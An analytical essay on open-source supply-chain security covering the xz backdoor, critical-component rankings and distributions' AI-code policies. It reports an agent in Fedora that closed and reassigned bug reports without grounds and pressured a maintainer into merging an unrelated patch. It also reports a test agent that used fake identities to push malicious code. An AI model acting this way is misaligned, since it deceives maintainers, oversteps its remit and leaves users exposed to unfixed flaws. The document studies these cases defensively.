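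Version 5.6.0 entered Debian unstable on 26 February and moved to testing on 5 March, since nobody had reported a serious bug during the waiting period. It also reached Rawhide (Fedora's permanent development branch), the Fedora 40 beta, openSUSE Tumbleweed and Kali Linux, among others. One warning sign was that Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, reported errors in the new library. A Fedora packager worked with Jia Tan in good faith to resolve the problem. Jia Tan then published version 5.6.1, which still contained a backdoor but hid the symptoms better.

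Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while measuring performance on a machine running Debian unstable. SSH logins had started to use too much processor time and take about half a second longer than they should. Freund remembered the odd Valgrind complaints, traced both problems to liblzma, told Debian privately on 28 March and published the finding the next day. Debian replaced the package immediately. Its tools normally upgrade only to a higher version number, so Debian labelled the older, safe code 5.6.1+really5.4.5.

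The distributors' position did not help them check the code. Packagers at several distributions accepted the release, built it and passed it on, and some distributions' own patch gave the attacker a way into SSH. Their staged releases helped a great deal, though, by keeping the backdoor out of the stable releases of Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat's commercial distribution for the 34 days between the release of 5.6.0 and Freund's announcement. LiteLLM's malware reached users at once because there was no such delay. Even with staged releases, the backdoor could have reached a very large number of servers if it had gone unreported for another month, because Fedora 40 and Ubuntu 24.04 were both due in late April.

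The attack is also good evidence against relying on upstream alone. Jia Tan controlled both merges and releases, so requiring a maintainer to approve every change would not have stopped the attack. A second maintainer reading every diff would still have missed the altered script, because it was never in a diff. A distributor could have compared the release archive with the repository, and could do the same for every component it carries. A program can do most of this tedious work, but someone would still have had to pick out the altered script from the harmless generated files.

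### The agent active in Fedora in May 2026

On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, wrote publicly to the contributor Nathan Giovannini, whose account seemed to be controlled by an unsupervised AI agent. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a report by the Linux news site LWN, lists what Williamson had found. The account had assigned itself dozens of bug reports after proposing related changes upstream. It had closed other reports with comments that only restated the problem or gave plausible-sounding but doubtful explanations.

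It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* explains that Fedora's packagers keep a bug report open after a flaw is fixed upstream, until the fix reaches Fedora's own package. If an agent closes the report early, the flaw disappears from the packager's list while users still have it.

The agent also submitted changes to several upstream projects, using at least two GitHub accounts. The projects included KDE's image viewer, an audio program, a tool that gives administrators of the LXQt desktop extra privileges, and the command-line tool openSUSE's packagers use to submit their work. The agent described another proposal, to the Anaconda installer, as a fix for a bug that made installation fail.

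The patch added split_lock_detect to the list of boot options that Anaconda copies to the newly installed system if the user started the installer with them. This option controls how the Linux kernel reacts to a particular slow kind of memory access, and it had no apparent connection with the bug. When a reviewer objected, the account replied with generated justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

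The patch was close to harmless, because it can affect only users who type that option when they start the installer. Anyone downstream would also have had trouble spotting it. According to Tutorial of Life (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, the change was titled "anaconda.conf: Add split_lock_detect to preserved_arguments". In March, Fedora had shipped an ordinary contributor's change with the same title except for the name of the option. A tester who saw only the changelog would have had no reason to treat the two changes differently.

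#### How far the patch got

Anaconda's developers released version 45.5 on 26 May with two of the account's changes. AI Beat (2026) credits Yanko Kaneti with noticing and reporting the strange activity in the bug tracker, which Williamson then investigated. The first suspicious change dated from 7 April, but the account didn't start reassigning bugs until 12 May, so the conspicuous activity had gone on for about two weeks. The Anaconda team had removed the changes from its source code by 28 May and released version 45.6 without them on 2 June.

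Version 45.5 most probably reached only Rawhide. Anaconda's version numbers follow Fedora's, and Fedora 44 was receiving versions that began with 44. Fedora (2026) opened the 45 series with an update that describes it as the new Rawhide. The source code branch that received the patch is weaker evidence of who got it because, according to Red Hat's *Update documentation on the new branching approach*, Anaconda's developers have used a single main branch since Fedora 43, including for Fedora's releases. A patch merged there can therefore reach ordinary users later unless someone removes it. The team removed this patch within days, long before Fedora 45 was due.

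Rawhide itself offers little protection. The settings on the update that opened the 45 series required only that automated tests pass, with no waiting time or votes from testers. An automated test of an installer checks whether the installation works, and the installation would have worked with this patch.

#### Who was behind it

Williamson received a reply in Giovannini's name the same day, saying that the credentials had been stolen and that someone else had run the agent. A public message in Giovannini's name repeated this and gave the address of an official GitHub account. Williamson pointed out that this account was an hour old and that the recent messages didn't read like Giovannini's earlier ones. Williamson left three possibilities open: the statement was true, Giovannini had run the agent all along, or an attacker still controlled the email address and was writing the replies. It's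 FOSS reports the theft as a fact, but the published exchange doesn't establish it. Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora member, removed Giovannini's Fedora account from its groups so it could no longer close or reassign bugs, which was sensible under any of the three explanations.

The motive is also unclear. AI Beat argues that an attacker preparing something worse would choose an installer, a privilege tool and a packaging tool. But the agent also approached an image viewer and an audio program, and Williamson found nothing in its activity that looked outright malicious. Someone may simply have set an agent to work on a list of open bugs. Tutorial of Life quotes a more careful comparison from Martin Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, who said that the preparation for an attack like the one on xz could look very similar, with a new contributor slowly gaining trust through harmless changes. Jia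 Tan needed more than two years for this. An agent can work on many projects at once and keep arguing without getting tired, so an attacker could attempt the same thing with much less effort.

#### Whether Fedora's position helped

Fedora's view across many components helped people notice the agent. The maintainers of each upstream project saw an eager newcomer with a patch or two, and the Anaconda team spent a lot of time on reviews before the replies began to seem odd. Fedora's bug tracker, which covers thousands of components, showed the same account taking over reports about packages it had nothing to do with. Williamson could then review the account's activity for the whole year and warn the other projects. Fedora's own records were especially useful because GitHub later disabled the main account and replaced its name with the placeholder "ghost", which made the agent's actions there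 hard to reconstruct.

Fedora's position as a distributor did not help to stop the patch. Version 45.5 was already out when Williamson wrote, and people became suspicious because of the account's behaviour, not because anyone had examined the release. The case is also an imperfect test of distributors because Red Hat's staff work on both Anaconda and Fedora. A distributor that packages a stranger's library would be more independent of the people who accepted the change, but would find it harder to get a bad patch removed within a day.

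The incident also supports the worry about concentrating control. If Fedora's packagers guard the software, their accounts become more valuable to attackers. It's FOSS reports that Fedora's developers discussed compulsory two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) after the xz attack, but the discussion led only to a recommendation for packagers with especially wide access. Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the GNOME desktop, used it nearly everywhere except at Fedora, because it didn't work properly with GNOME's tools for renewing a login. Two-factor authentication might not have prevented this incident, since much of the activity took place in the bug tracker, which has separate accounts. But an attacker who stole a packager's account could do much more damage than closing bug reports.

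### An attempt that a maintainer refused

In July 2026 an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a real maintainer to approve it. According to the Institute's *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026), the maintainer refused, and only human vigilance stopped several of the agents' attempts. Distributors played no part because the code never reached a release.

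## Which components count as critical, and who decides?

At PyPI's 2025 upload rate, spending an hour checking each file would take more than 1,300 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, and much of that time would go into packages that hardly anyone uses. Whoever chooses which releases to check closely would normally pick critical dependencies, the components whose failure or compromise would harm very many other programs or users. Registries, foundations and governments have drawn up lists of these components in quite different ways.

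The lists differ partly because their makers use them for different purposes. A flaw in the Linux kernel could do enormous harm, but thousands of people work on the kernel. A small image library with one tired maintainer could do less harm but is more likely to go wrong. A foundation giving out grants might rank the library first, while a registry deciding whose accounts to protect would start with the most widely used components.

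### Popular packages and compulsory two-factor login

In July 2022 PyPI classed a project as critical if it was in the top 1% by downloads over the previous six months. According to PyPI's *Security Key Giveaway*, this covered more than 3,500 of its roughly 350,000 projects, and PyPI recalculated the list daily. A project couldn't opt out, and it kept the status indefinitely, even if people stopped using it. All its maintainers and owners would soon need two-factor authentication to publish or change anything. PyPI offered eligible maintainers and owners free security keys, small devices that serve as the second factor.

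npm had started a few months earlier, after attackers took over a series of accounts that had no second factor. GitHub's *Enhanced 2FA experience for your npm account* gives the timetable. Maintainers of the top 100 packages had to use two-factor authentication from 1 February 2022, and those of the top 500 from 31 May. Later that year GitHub planned to add the maintainers of any package with more than one million weekly downloads or 500 dependents.

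Under these thresholds, the number of critical projects can rise even if no component becomes more important. At PyPI's current rate of new projects, a top-1% rule would add about 3,300 a year. A fixed threshold of a million weekly downloads isn't affected by the number of projects, but more packages pass it whenever companies set their servers to rebuild programs more often.

PyPI's announcement drew both "commendation and concern", according to the technical council of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a group of companies and individual developers. PyPI (2023) later acknowledged that some people had decided to distribute their code elsewhere. Markus Unterwaditzer developed atomicwrites, a popular library that helps programs save files safely. He deleted it from PyPI and published it again to get rid of its critical status, according to Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical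 projects, developer pushes back* (2022). He objected to spending his free time on a rule that mainly helped companies satisfy their auditors. Deleting the project also removed old versions that other programs still needed.

Two-factor authentication takes a few minutes to set up, so the burden was small. The objection is more convincing as a point of principle. Volunteers who publish free code don't choose whether it becomes critical, because other people make it critical by using it. A registry that can impose a login rule on critical projects could later impose slower releases or require volunteers to answer reviewers' questions, which would take them far more time. On the other hand, PyPI is a free service too, and when an attacker takes over an account, the people harmed had no say in how its owner protected it.

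PyPI at first required two-factor authentication only for the top 1% of projects, because they were likely to be the most valuable targets and because it worried about the effects of a wider mandate. In January 2024 it began requiring it from everyone who maintains a project, which made the distinction unnecessary. A registry can apply a rule to everyone when doing so takes few resources. It couldn't have people review every component, so a list of components for human review has to be much better at identifying the right ones.

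### The OpenSSF criticality score

OpenSSF's *Criticality Score* combines ten signals about a project into one number, using a formula by Rob Pike, one of the designers of the Go programming language:

C = (1 / Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))

Here S is the value of a signal, such as the number of contributors, T is the signal's threshold, and α is its weight. Each signal gives a fraction between 0 and 1, which reaches 1 when S reaches T. The formula takes the average of these fractions, weighted by α. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* explains that the logarithms reduce the effect of very large values and the thresholds limit how much any one signal can add.

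The table shows this calculation for two invented projects. One is an old C compression library with a dozen contributors. The other is a fashionable two-year-old web framework with a tenth as many recorded dependents.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold | Library | Adds | Framework | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 180 | 1.00 | 24 | 0.67 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 5 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.00 |
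| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 12 | 0.60 | 400 | 1.41 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.29 | 8 | 0.92 |
| Commits per week | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 50 | 0.57 |
| Releases in the last year | 0.5 | 26 | 1 | 0.11 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Issues closed in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.06 | 500 | 0.36 |
| Issues updated in 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 4 | 0.09 | 900 | 0.40 |
| Comments per issue | 1 | 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.58 |
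| Dependents | 2 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 1.51 | 2,000 | 1.16 |
| Total | 8.5 | | | 3.60 | | 6.57 |

Dividing by 8.5 gives the library a score of 0.42 and the framework 0.77. Because of the logarithm, the library's tenfold lead in dependents adds only 0.04 to its score, and the framework gains far more than that from contributors, commits and discussion. Those measures show how active a project is, but a component with little activity can still be needed everywhere. They may be reasonable signs of importance for a project like Kubernetes, the server-management program that OpenSSF uses as its example and that scores 0.991.

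OpenSSF estimates "dependents" by counting how often commit messages mention the project, since developers tend to name a component when they move to a new version of it. OpenSSF calls this method "hack-ish" but chose it because it works for C and C++, where no registry records what depends on what. The negative weight also makes the divisor smaller, so a project that reached every positive threshold and had just been updated would score 9.5 divided by 8.5, or about 1.12, on a scale that is supposed to end at 1.

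A maintainer can raise the score without gaining users. Nesbitt (2026), in *The Mismeasure of Open Source*, points out that coding agents can now run on a schedule and steadily produce plausible maintenance commits under a person's name. Nesbitt runs ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data from registries and supplies data to several of these scoring efforts. If the maintainer of the invented library sets an agent to make 50 commits a week and publish 30 releases a year, and the library is updated this month, its score rises from 0.42 to 0.57 with no other changes.

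OpenSSF publishes the results to help people decide where to improve security, but doesn't require anything of the projects it scores. Other organisations can use lists like this for their own purposes. For example, the Australian Cyber Security Centre took the dataset for a report on memory safety from a list by the OpenSSF working group that also maintains the score.

### Counting indirect dependents

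Downloads and commit messages are indirect evidence of which components depend on which. With a full record of dependencies, someone could count a component's dependents directly, but would have to decide whether to include transitive ones, which depend on it through other components.

Suppose 1,000 programs use a web framework, the framework uses a parser, and the parser uses a compression library, which another 50 programs also use directly. The framework has 1,000 direct dependents, the compression library has 51 and the parser has one. Including transitive dependents raises the compression library to 1,052 and the parser to 1,001, while the framework stays at 1,000. A component always ranks above the software that uses it when transitive dependents are included, because everything that depends on that software also depends on the component.

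A transitive count is closer to what matters for security, since malicious code in the compression library could reach all 1,000 programs. However, it gives every connection equal weight. Some of the programs may never compress anything, and a flaw in code they never run may not harm them, although malware that runs on installation still would.

The Linux Foundation and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science have published the best-known rankings based on actual use. Their Census II, released in March 2022, identified more than a thousand of the most widely deployed application libraries (Linux Foundation, 2022). The data came from firms that scan companies' software for open-source components, so the researchers could count the components companies had built into their products, however those components got there. They ranked npm packages separately from the rest, and published separate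 rankings for direct use and for direct and indirect use combined. Census III followed in December 2024, with data from more than 10,000 companies.

Separating npm was sensible, because JavaScript developers like to split their code into tiny packages. According to Nesbitt, a helper that pads text can have tens of thousands of declared dependents on npm, while a C compression library built into every browser may have a few dozen. A Rust team might also publish forty packages from one repository where a Python team would publish one. The Rust project would appear forty times in the dependency graph, and the links between its own packages would make each look more important.

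The censuses placed no duties on maintainers. They cover application libraries, which developers choose for their own programs. The system libraries beneath these, which distributions build and ship, are harder to count.

### What the counts leave out

In March 2026, a project-health dashboard reported 10,467 downloads of curl in a year. Nesbitt, whose service supplied that figure, estimates that curl has about twenty billion installations. The download figure was accurate, but it covered only the few distribution channels that track downloads. It missed most copies of curl, which come with a Linux distribution or inside another product. Go modules have no public download counts either.

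Nesbitt's main complaint is that scoring systems record missing usage data as zeros, so readers of the ranking can't tell an unused project from one whose use nobody could measure. If the ranking starts from the most-downloaded packages, the unmeasured project doesn't appear at all.

GitHub data have similar gaps. GitHub links only a few hundred of curl's more than 3,600 contributors to accounts, because the others sent patches from email addresses not registered with GitHub. Counting 300 contributors instead of all of them would lower curl's criticality score by about 0.07. OpenSSF builds its published lists only from projects on GitHub, but PostgreSQL, SQLite and most GNU projects do their main development elsewhere. Some of these have a copy on GitHub where nobody reviews pull requests, and a scoring program can mistake that copy for the project itself.

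The errors matter more because they tend to occur together. An old C library is likely to have few recorded downloads, no recorded dependents and discussion on a mailing list. It is also likely to show little recent activity, because the file format it reads hasn't changed for years. It therefore loses points on nearly every signal. Nesbitt argues that existing tools are worst at finding the projects they were built to find.

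Distributions could fill some of these gaps. When Debian's tools build a program, they record which shared C libraries it needs, so Debian can count dependents that no language registry lists. The count would still miss code that developers have copied into their own programs and software that companies install outside the distribution. But for system software, Debian's dependency records are probably a better starting point than GitHub stars. The GitHub copy of libxml2, which parses the XML data format and has long been a standard part of Linux systems, has only 735 stars.

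### Defining critical software by what it does

The US government avoided counting altogether. After the SolarWinds attack, President Biden's executive order of May 2021 instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define critical software, and NIST published its definition that June. Software is critical if it contains, or directly depends on, a component with at least one of these attributes:

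- it runs with elevated privileges or manages privileges;
- it has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources;
- it controls access to data or to operational technology, such as industrial machinery;
- it performs a function critical to trust;
- it operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

NIST also listed initial product categories, including operating systems, web browsers, backup software and tools that manage users' identities. The definition doesn't consider popularity, so a firewall with 200 customers can qualify, while a date-formatting library with a billion installs a month may not. This makes sense for a government that wants to protect its own systems, and the attributes are hard to fake with automated downloads or commits. The duties fell mainly on federal agencies, which had to protect the critical software they used with measures such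 as multi-factor login and prompt updates. The definition itself gave no new duties to a volunteer whose library ended up in such a product. The EU also sorts some products into important and critical classes, largely by function.

A registry would find this definition hard to apply, because a library's function depends on the program that uses it. The definition also doesn't treat a harmless-looking library as critical just because a privileged program uses it, although it does treat a program as critical if it uses a privileged component.

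Fedora's list of "critical path" packages starts with functions such as booting the machine, logging in, connecting to a network and installing updates, then adds the packages those functions depend on. Fedora requires more testing for updates to these packages.

### Where xz stood on the lists

The compression tools backdoored in 2024 are a useful test because a census had scored them nine years earlier. The Linux Foundation started its Core Infrastructure Initiative after Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and wanted to find other projects that needed help. *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments* (Wheeler and Khakimov, 2015) describes a risk index for Debian packages. A package got five points if nobody had contributed in the past year, or four if one to three people had. It got up to three points for previously reported vulnerabilities, two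 for being written in C or C++, and more points for popularity, exposure to attackers and the lack of a website.

*Revisiting the 2015 Open Source Census* (Nesbitt, 2026) found xz at row 254 of the census's spreadsheet of 428 projects, with 6 of a possible 13 points. The census's data source had counted five contributors in the past year, so xz got no points for having too few. According to Nesbitt, the five were really one exhausted person. Under the weights Wheeler and Khakimov published, a count of one would have added four points, and a total of 10 would have put xz above libxml2, which was at row 148 with 8.

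Nesbitt also argues that a second active committer would have moved xz further down. This isn't quite right under the published weights, because projects with one, two or three contributors all get four points, and the points drop only with a fourth contributor. But the general criticism is fair. Jia Tan's arrival made the project look healthier on any measure that rewards having more contributors, even though Jia Tan was the threat. In the criticality score, by contrast, an extra contributor makes a project count as slightly more important, which would at least have drawn attention to xz.

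On its own, the index ranked ftp, telnet, whois and a small program that displays the computer's name among the riskiest packages. Wheeler and Khakimov therefore reviewed the high-scoring packages themselves and drew up a somewhat better list, which included xz with the comment that a vulnerability in it "could be very serious". OpenSSF's introduction to the report, *Census I Whitepaper*, now points to this entry. It was hardly a prediction, because the list has more than forty entries and the reviewers reserved their strongest warning for eight other projects, among them the compression tools gzip, bzip2 and zlib.

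Some components were never scored. The 428 projects didn't include sudo or polkit, which both let ordinary users run commands with an administrator's rights. Researchers disclosed a serious flaw in sudo in 2021 and another in polkit in 2022, in code that dated from 2011 and 2009 respectively.

The other methods would have had mixed results with xz. It wasn't a Python or JavaScript package, so neither PyPI's nor npm's rules applied to it. On a plain reading, the US definition covered the operating systems that contained xz but didn't single out xz itself. Fedora's critical path almost certainly included xz's library, liblzma, because Fedora's own installation tools use it, but the backdoor still reached Fedora's development versions. Listing a component protects it only if the extra check that follows can detect the attack. Compulsory two-factor login wouldn't have helped, because Jia Tan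 was logging in to a legitimate account.

### Newcomers and manipulation

Coding agents may make rankings change faster. Many developers use the same few models, so a library that one popular model starts using often could gain users at thousands of companies within weeks. A six-month download count reacts slowly to this. In a made-up example, suppose a project needs 5 million downloads in six months to count as critical, and a new library starts getting 100,000 a day. The library would take 50 days to qualify, and its releases would get only the ordinary checks until then. With a one-month window and a threshold of about 830,000, it would qualify in just over eight days, but anyone trying to fake critical status would also need only a sixth as many downloads.

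A developer might fake a component's popularity to get it on the list if being listed brought funding. Fake popularity is already common on GitHub, where a study by He and colleagues identified about six million suspected fake stars from 2019 to 2024, according to Nesbitt. An attacker would usually prefer a component with many users and no extra checks. Reducing a popular package's downloads to get it off the list is hard, and it would have been pointless under PyPI's rule that critical status is permanent. Adding a new dependency to the package is easier. In 2018 a new maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, made it depend on a little-known package called flatmap-stream, which then delivered code for stealing cryptocurrency. A list based on past downloads would have included event-stream and missed flatmap-stream. A distributor can close this gap by treating any new dependency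 of a critical component as critical from the first day.

None of the designations described here depends on whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A distributor could require a person to read only the agent-written changes in listed components. But agents' work often goes unlabelled, so it would be safer to have a person read the changes in every release of a listed component, though this would mean more reading.

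Publishing a list could also help attackers choose targets. A popularity ranking adds little to what they can already find, because download counts are public. The 2015 census was more revealing because its comments identified widely used projects that had no working bug tracker or had nearly stopped releasing updates. But the people who could help needed the same information. libexpat, another XML parser, topped the spreadsheet with all 13 points and a comment that maintenance seemed to have "effectively halted". It received money from the Core Infrastructure Initiative as a result, and Nesbitt describes it as actively maintained today. libxml2 was on the same public list but didn't get the help it needed. Its only maintainer stepped down in 2025, after announcing that they would no longer handle confidential security reports, because the unpaid work had become a part-time job.

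## What do distributions' rules on AI-written code cover?

Many distributions distinguish between human-written and AI-written code in their rules for contributions, unlike the makers of critical-component lists. Gentoo, whose users compile much of their software themselves, banned AI-written contributions in 2024. In October 2025, Fedora decided to allow them, and Debian did the same in August 2026.

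The Linux distributions' bans apply only to what the distribution's own contributors write, such as build instructions, documentation and patches. They don't apply to upstream code, which makes up most of what users install. Suppose again that an agent writes the twelve-line leap-year fix. If the library's maintainer merges it, a Gentoo packager is allowed to ship the next release with the fix inside. If the packager instead asks an agent for the same twelve lines and adds them to Gentoo's package as a patch, that breaks the ban, even though users get identical code.

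The table compares the main rules as they stood in late 2026, along with those of the Linux kernel, which every Linux distribution ships.

| | Applies to | AI-written contributions | Disclosure | Upstream code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Contributors to Gentoo | Banned | No separate rule | Exempt |
| NetBSD | Developers who commit code to NetBSD | Banned without written approval | No separate rule | NetBSD writes its own kernel, so the rule covers that |
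| Pop!_OS | Contributors to its own projects | Banned | No separate rule | Outside the rule |
| Fedora | Contributors to Fedora | Allowed | Required if a significant part is unedited AI output | Not mentioned |
| Debian | Contributors to Debian | Allowed | Encouraged | Not mentioned |
| Linux kernel | Anyone who submits a patch | Allowed | Required until October 2026, when maintainers agreed to drop the rule | The kernel is itself upstream |

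### The bans

Gentoo's policy forbids content that contributors made with the help of "Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". When Debian's members discussed a policy of their own in February 2026, one participant cited Gentoo as a distribution that had banned AI to stay stable. wRAR (2026), in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, replied that Gentoo's policy explicitly doesn't apply to upstream code, so it has little bearing on how stable a user's system is.

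NetBSD, a separate operating system rather than a Linux distribution, goes further. Its developers write the kernel and many of the basic tools. Under its guidelines, AI-generated code is presumed to be "tainted", and developers may not commit it without prior written approval from core, the group that leads the project. The rule therefore covers code that Gentoo or Debian would get from upstream. NetBSD's users still install applications written by other projects, so even they have no guarantee that their machines are free of AI-written code.

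Gloor (2026) keeps a list of such policies in *Which Linux distros have banned AI code?*, last checked on 30 November 2026. Besides Gentoo, the list includes aerynOS, Chimera, elementary OS, Nura (formerly postmarketOS), secureblue and, as the newest addition, Pop!_OS. Pop!_OS's rule covers code, comments and descriptions in anything people submit to its own projects.

Several of these distributions are built on others. Pop!_OS and elementary OS take most of their packages from Ubuntu. Ubuntu takes most of its own from Debian, which allows AI-written contributions. secureblue builds on Fedora, which also allows them. The bans in these derived distributions therefore don't even cover most of the packaging work behind the system. Gloor tells readers that there is "technically no way to escape AI on Linux", and advises those who choose Gentoo to consider the version that uses OpenRC instead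 of the more common systemd, because OpenRC's developers ban AI contributions and systemd's don't. A user who wants less AI-written code thus has to look up each upstream project's policy, not just the distribution's.

### Fedora's conditions

Fedora's council approved its policy in October 2025, and GamingOnLinux reproduces the text. Contributors may use AI but must take responsibility for the quality, licensing and usefulness of what they submit. They must disclose AI use when a significant part of a contribution is unchanged AI output. For other uses, the policy only recommends disclosure where it might be useful, and contributors don't have to mention spelling correction. The usual form of disclosure is an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, the note that accompanies each change in a project's history.

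Contributors can interpret the threshold loosely. A packager who accepts 200 lines from an agent and rewrites a few could argue in good faith that the result no longer counts as unchanged output.

Fedora also limits the use of AI in reviewing contributions. Reviewers may use it for analysis and suggestions, but it may not make the sole or final decision on a contribution when that decision is a matter of judgment. Automated tests are allowed. If an automated system accepts a change, the person who authorised the acceptance remains accountable. Projects that would change how Fedora works or greatly increase the number of contributions need a separate discussion with the council.

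All of this concerns contributions to Fedora. The policy doesn't ask packagers to find out how upstream wrote the code they package.

### Debian's vote

Debian's members voted from 15 to 28 August 2026 on eight proposals about AI. The strictest would have added a ban to the Social Contract, Debian's stated commitments to its users and to free software. The most permissive would have treated Debian's existing standards as enough. Proposals in between would have discouraged AI, allowed it with conditions, or banned only its output.

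Voters ranked the proposals together with a ninth choice, "None of the above". For each pair of choices, Debian counted how many ballots ranked one above the other. To remain eligible, a proposal had to be ranked above "None of the above" on more ballots than it was ranked below it. The ban needed three times as many because it would have changed the Social Contract. The winner was the eligible proposal that beat each of the others. The table lists the proposals roughly from strictest to most permissive, using the texts and results in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026).

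| Proposal | AI-written contributions | Disclosure | Against "None of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban via Social Contract | Banned | No separate rule | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Debian is created by humans | AI output banned, AI research and analysis allowed | No separate rule | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Reject LLMs as far as practical | Discouraged, and banned in messages to people | Required | 176–230 | 127–272 |
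| Climate destruction is a deal breaker | Discouraged | Encouraged | 225–176 | 154–244 |
| A cautious approach | Discouraged | Encouraged | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Allow with conditions | Allowed | Expected for substantial use | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| Accept for Debian-specific work | Allowed | Expected | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Responsible use (winner) | Allowed | Encouraged | 281–126 | – |

(LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI system behind coding agents.)

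Debian (2026) counted 425 votes, from about 41% of its 1,045 members. The proposed ban got 144 votes to 257, so it would have failed even if it had needed only a simple majority instead of 3:1. The winning proposal beat the ban 287 to 115 in the direct comparison.

The winner also beat "Allow with conditions", the closest rival with a disclosure rule, by 203 to 148. This suggests that most members didn't want to require disclosure, but some may have voted on other differences between the two texts. For example, the losing text included a request for contributors to check whether an AI tool's terms of use conflict with free distribution, and the winning text is more positive about AI's benefits for productivity.

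Opposition to AI was stronger than the final result suggests. "Debian is created by humans" would have banned AI output in packaging, patches, bug reports and messages, and it beat "None of the above" by 213 to 192. It would have passed if it had been the only proposal and people had voted the same way. It lost because voters preferred each of the other five remaining proposals.

#### What the winning text asks

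Under the winning text, contributors should understand, review and test AI output, and modify it where appropriate, before it goes into Debian. They should not give outside AI services confidential material, such as passwords, private messages or details of security flaws that Debian hasn't made public, without explicit authorisation. Anyone planning bulk changes, such as automated patches to hundreds of packages, should first seek the project's agreement, and a person has to oversee the process and answer for the results.

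Disclosure is voluntary. Debian takes no position on who, if anyone, owns the copyright in AI output, and leaves contributors to judge whether they can justify submitting it. The text doesn't address whether individual maintainers may refuse AI-written patches, although the "cautious approach" would have explicitly allowed this. Debian can revise its position later without another vote.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, notes that reviewers still have only the diff to work with. Debian restated its existing expectation of human review and left contributors to apply it. Software can't enforce this expectation the way it can enforce Debian's rule on reproducible builds, because no program can check whether a packager understood a patch.

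Debian's members probably didn't mean to make packagers review AI-written upstream code, although one sentence in the winning text could be read that way. It requires contributors to understand and test AI output "before incorporating it into Debian". Read literally, that might oblige a packager to read every agent-written change in a new upstream version before uploading it. But the surrounding sentences concern AI tools that contributors use themselves, and Debian's packaging manual treats comparing upstream versions as optional. Reviewing upstream changes would also be a large new duty that few members would have time to carry out.

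### The kernel's disclosure tags

The kernel's rules began with an agreement at the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a meeting of its leading developers. Levin then drafted a guide to AI coding assistants, which came out with Linux 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, AI-assisted patches have to comply with the kernel's licence, and only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line. With this line, the submitter certifies the right to contribute the code and accepts responsibility for it. AI-assisted patches were also supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model version. The kernel's instructions said that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work", a passage that Layton (2026) proposed deleting in July 2026.

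Layton gave three reasons, quoted in a reply by Pinchart (2026) on the kernel's mailing list: not everyone followed the rule, the tag gave AI companies free advertising, and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, answered the first point with "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (Stoakes, 2026).

Other developers looked for a compromise. Christian Brauner suggested shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", with no product names. Corbet (2026) proposed this version for discussion and asked whether it would satisfy at least one maintainer who was removing the tags from patches before applying them. Konstantin Ryabitsev showed that an agent could easily learn to add what it had been used for, such as design, code or tests. Brauner (2026) also proposed dropping the general rule and letting each part of the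 kernel set its own.

The short tag would have removed the advertising, but also the most useful information for anyone checking the code later. Suppose researchers discover that a particular model often writes code that fails to release a lock, causing programs to freeze. If the tags included model versions, a distributor could list the patches that model helped write and inspect those first, instead of searching through every patch tagged "LLM".

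The maintainers settled the matter at their next summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The following day Levin, who had drafted the original guide, sent the mailing list a patch to remove the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the reasoning. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test version, carried the tag, while developers believed AI use was far more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others left the tag out on purpose, so a maintainer couldn't conclude anything from a missing tag.

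Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are worth having even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and leads its development, rejected any rule against particular tools and asked only that developers understand what they are doing. By 16 October several prominent maintainers had backed the patch, but nobody had merged it. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, was certain it would be merged.

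The change doesn't affect the sign-off or the kernel's other guidance on generated content. Kernel developers have also begun to use AI to check patches. Posch reports that Jakub Kicinski secured a budget for reviews with models from Meta, and that several models examine each patch to reduce false findings. These reviews can cover every patch, including those a tag would miss because their authors don't disclose using AI.

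### Why the bans exempt upstream

The 10% figure also explains why Linux distributions don't extend their bans to upstream code. About 1,850 changes in a single kernel version carried the AI tag, and an unknown number of others should have. In November 2026, a test version of Linux 7.4 contained many AI-assisted fixes, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026). A distribution that refused all AI-assisted code would have to stay on an old kernel and write its own security fixes. Removing only the tagged changes wouldn't help much, because later changes build on them and the untagged AI-assisted changes would remain.

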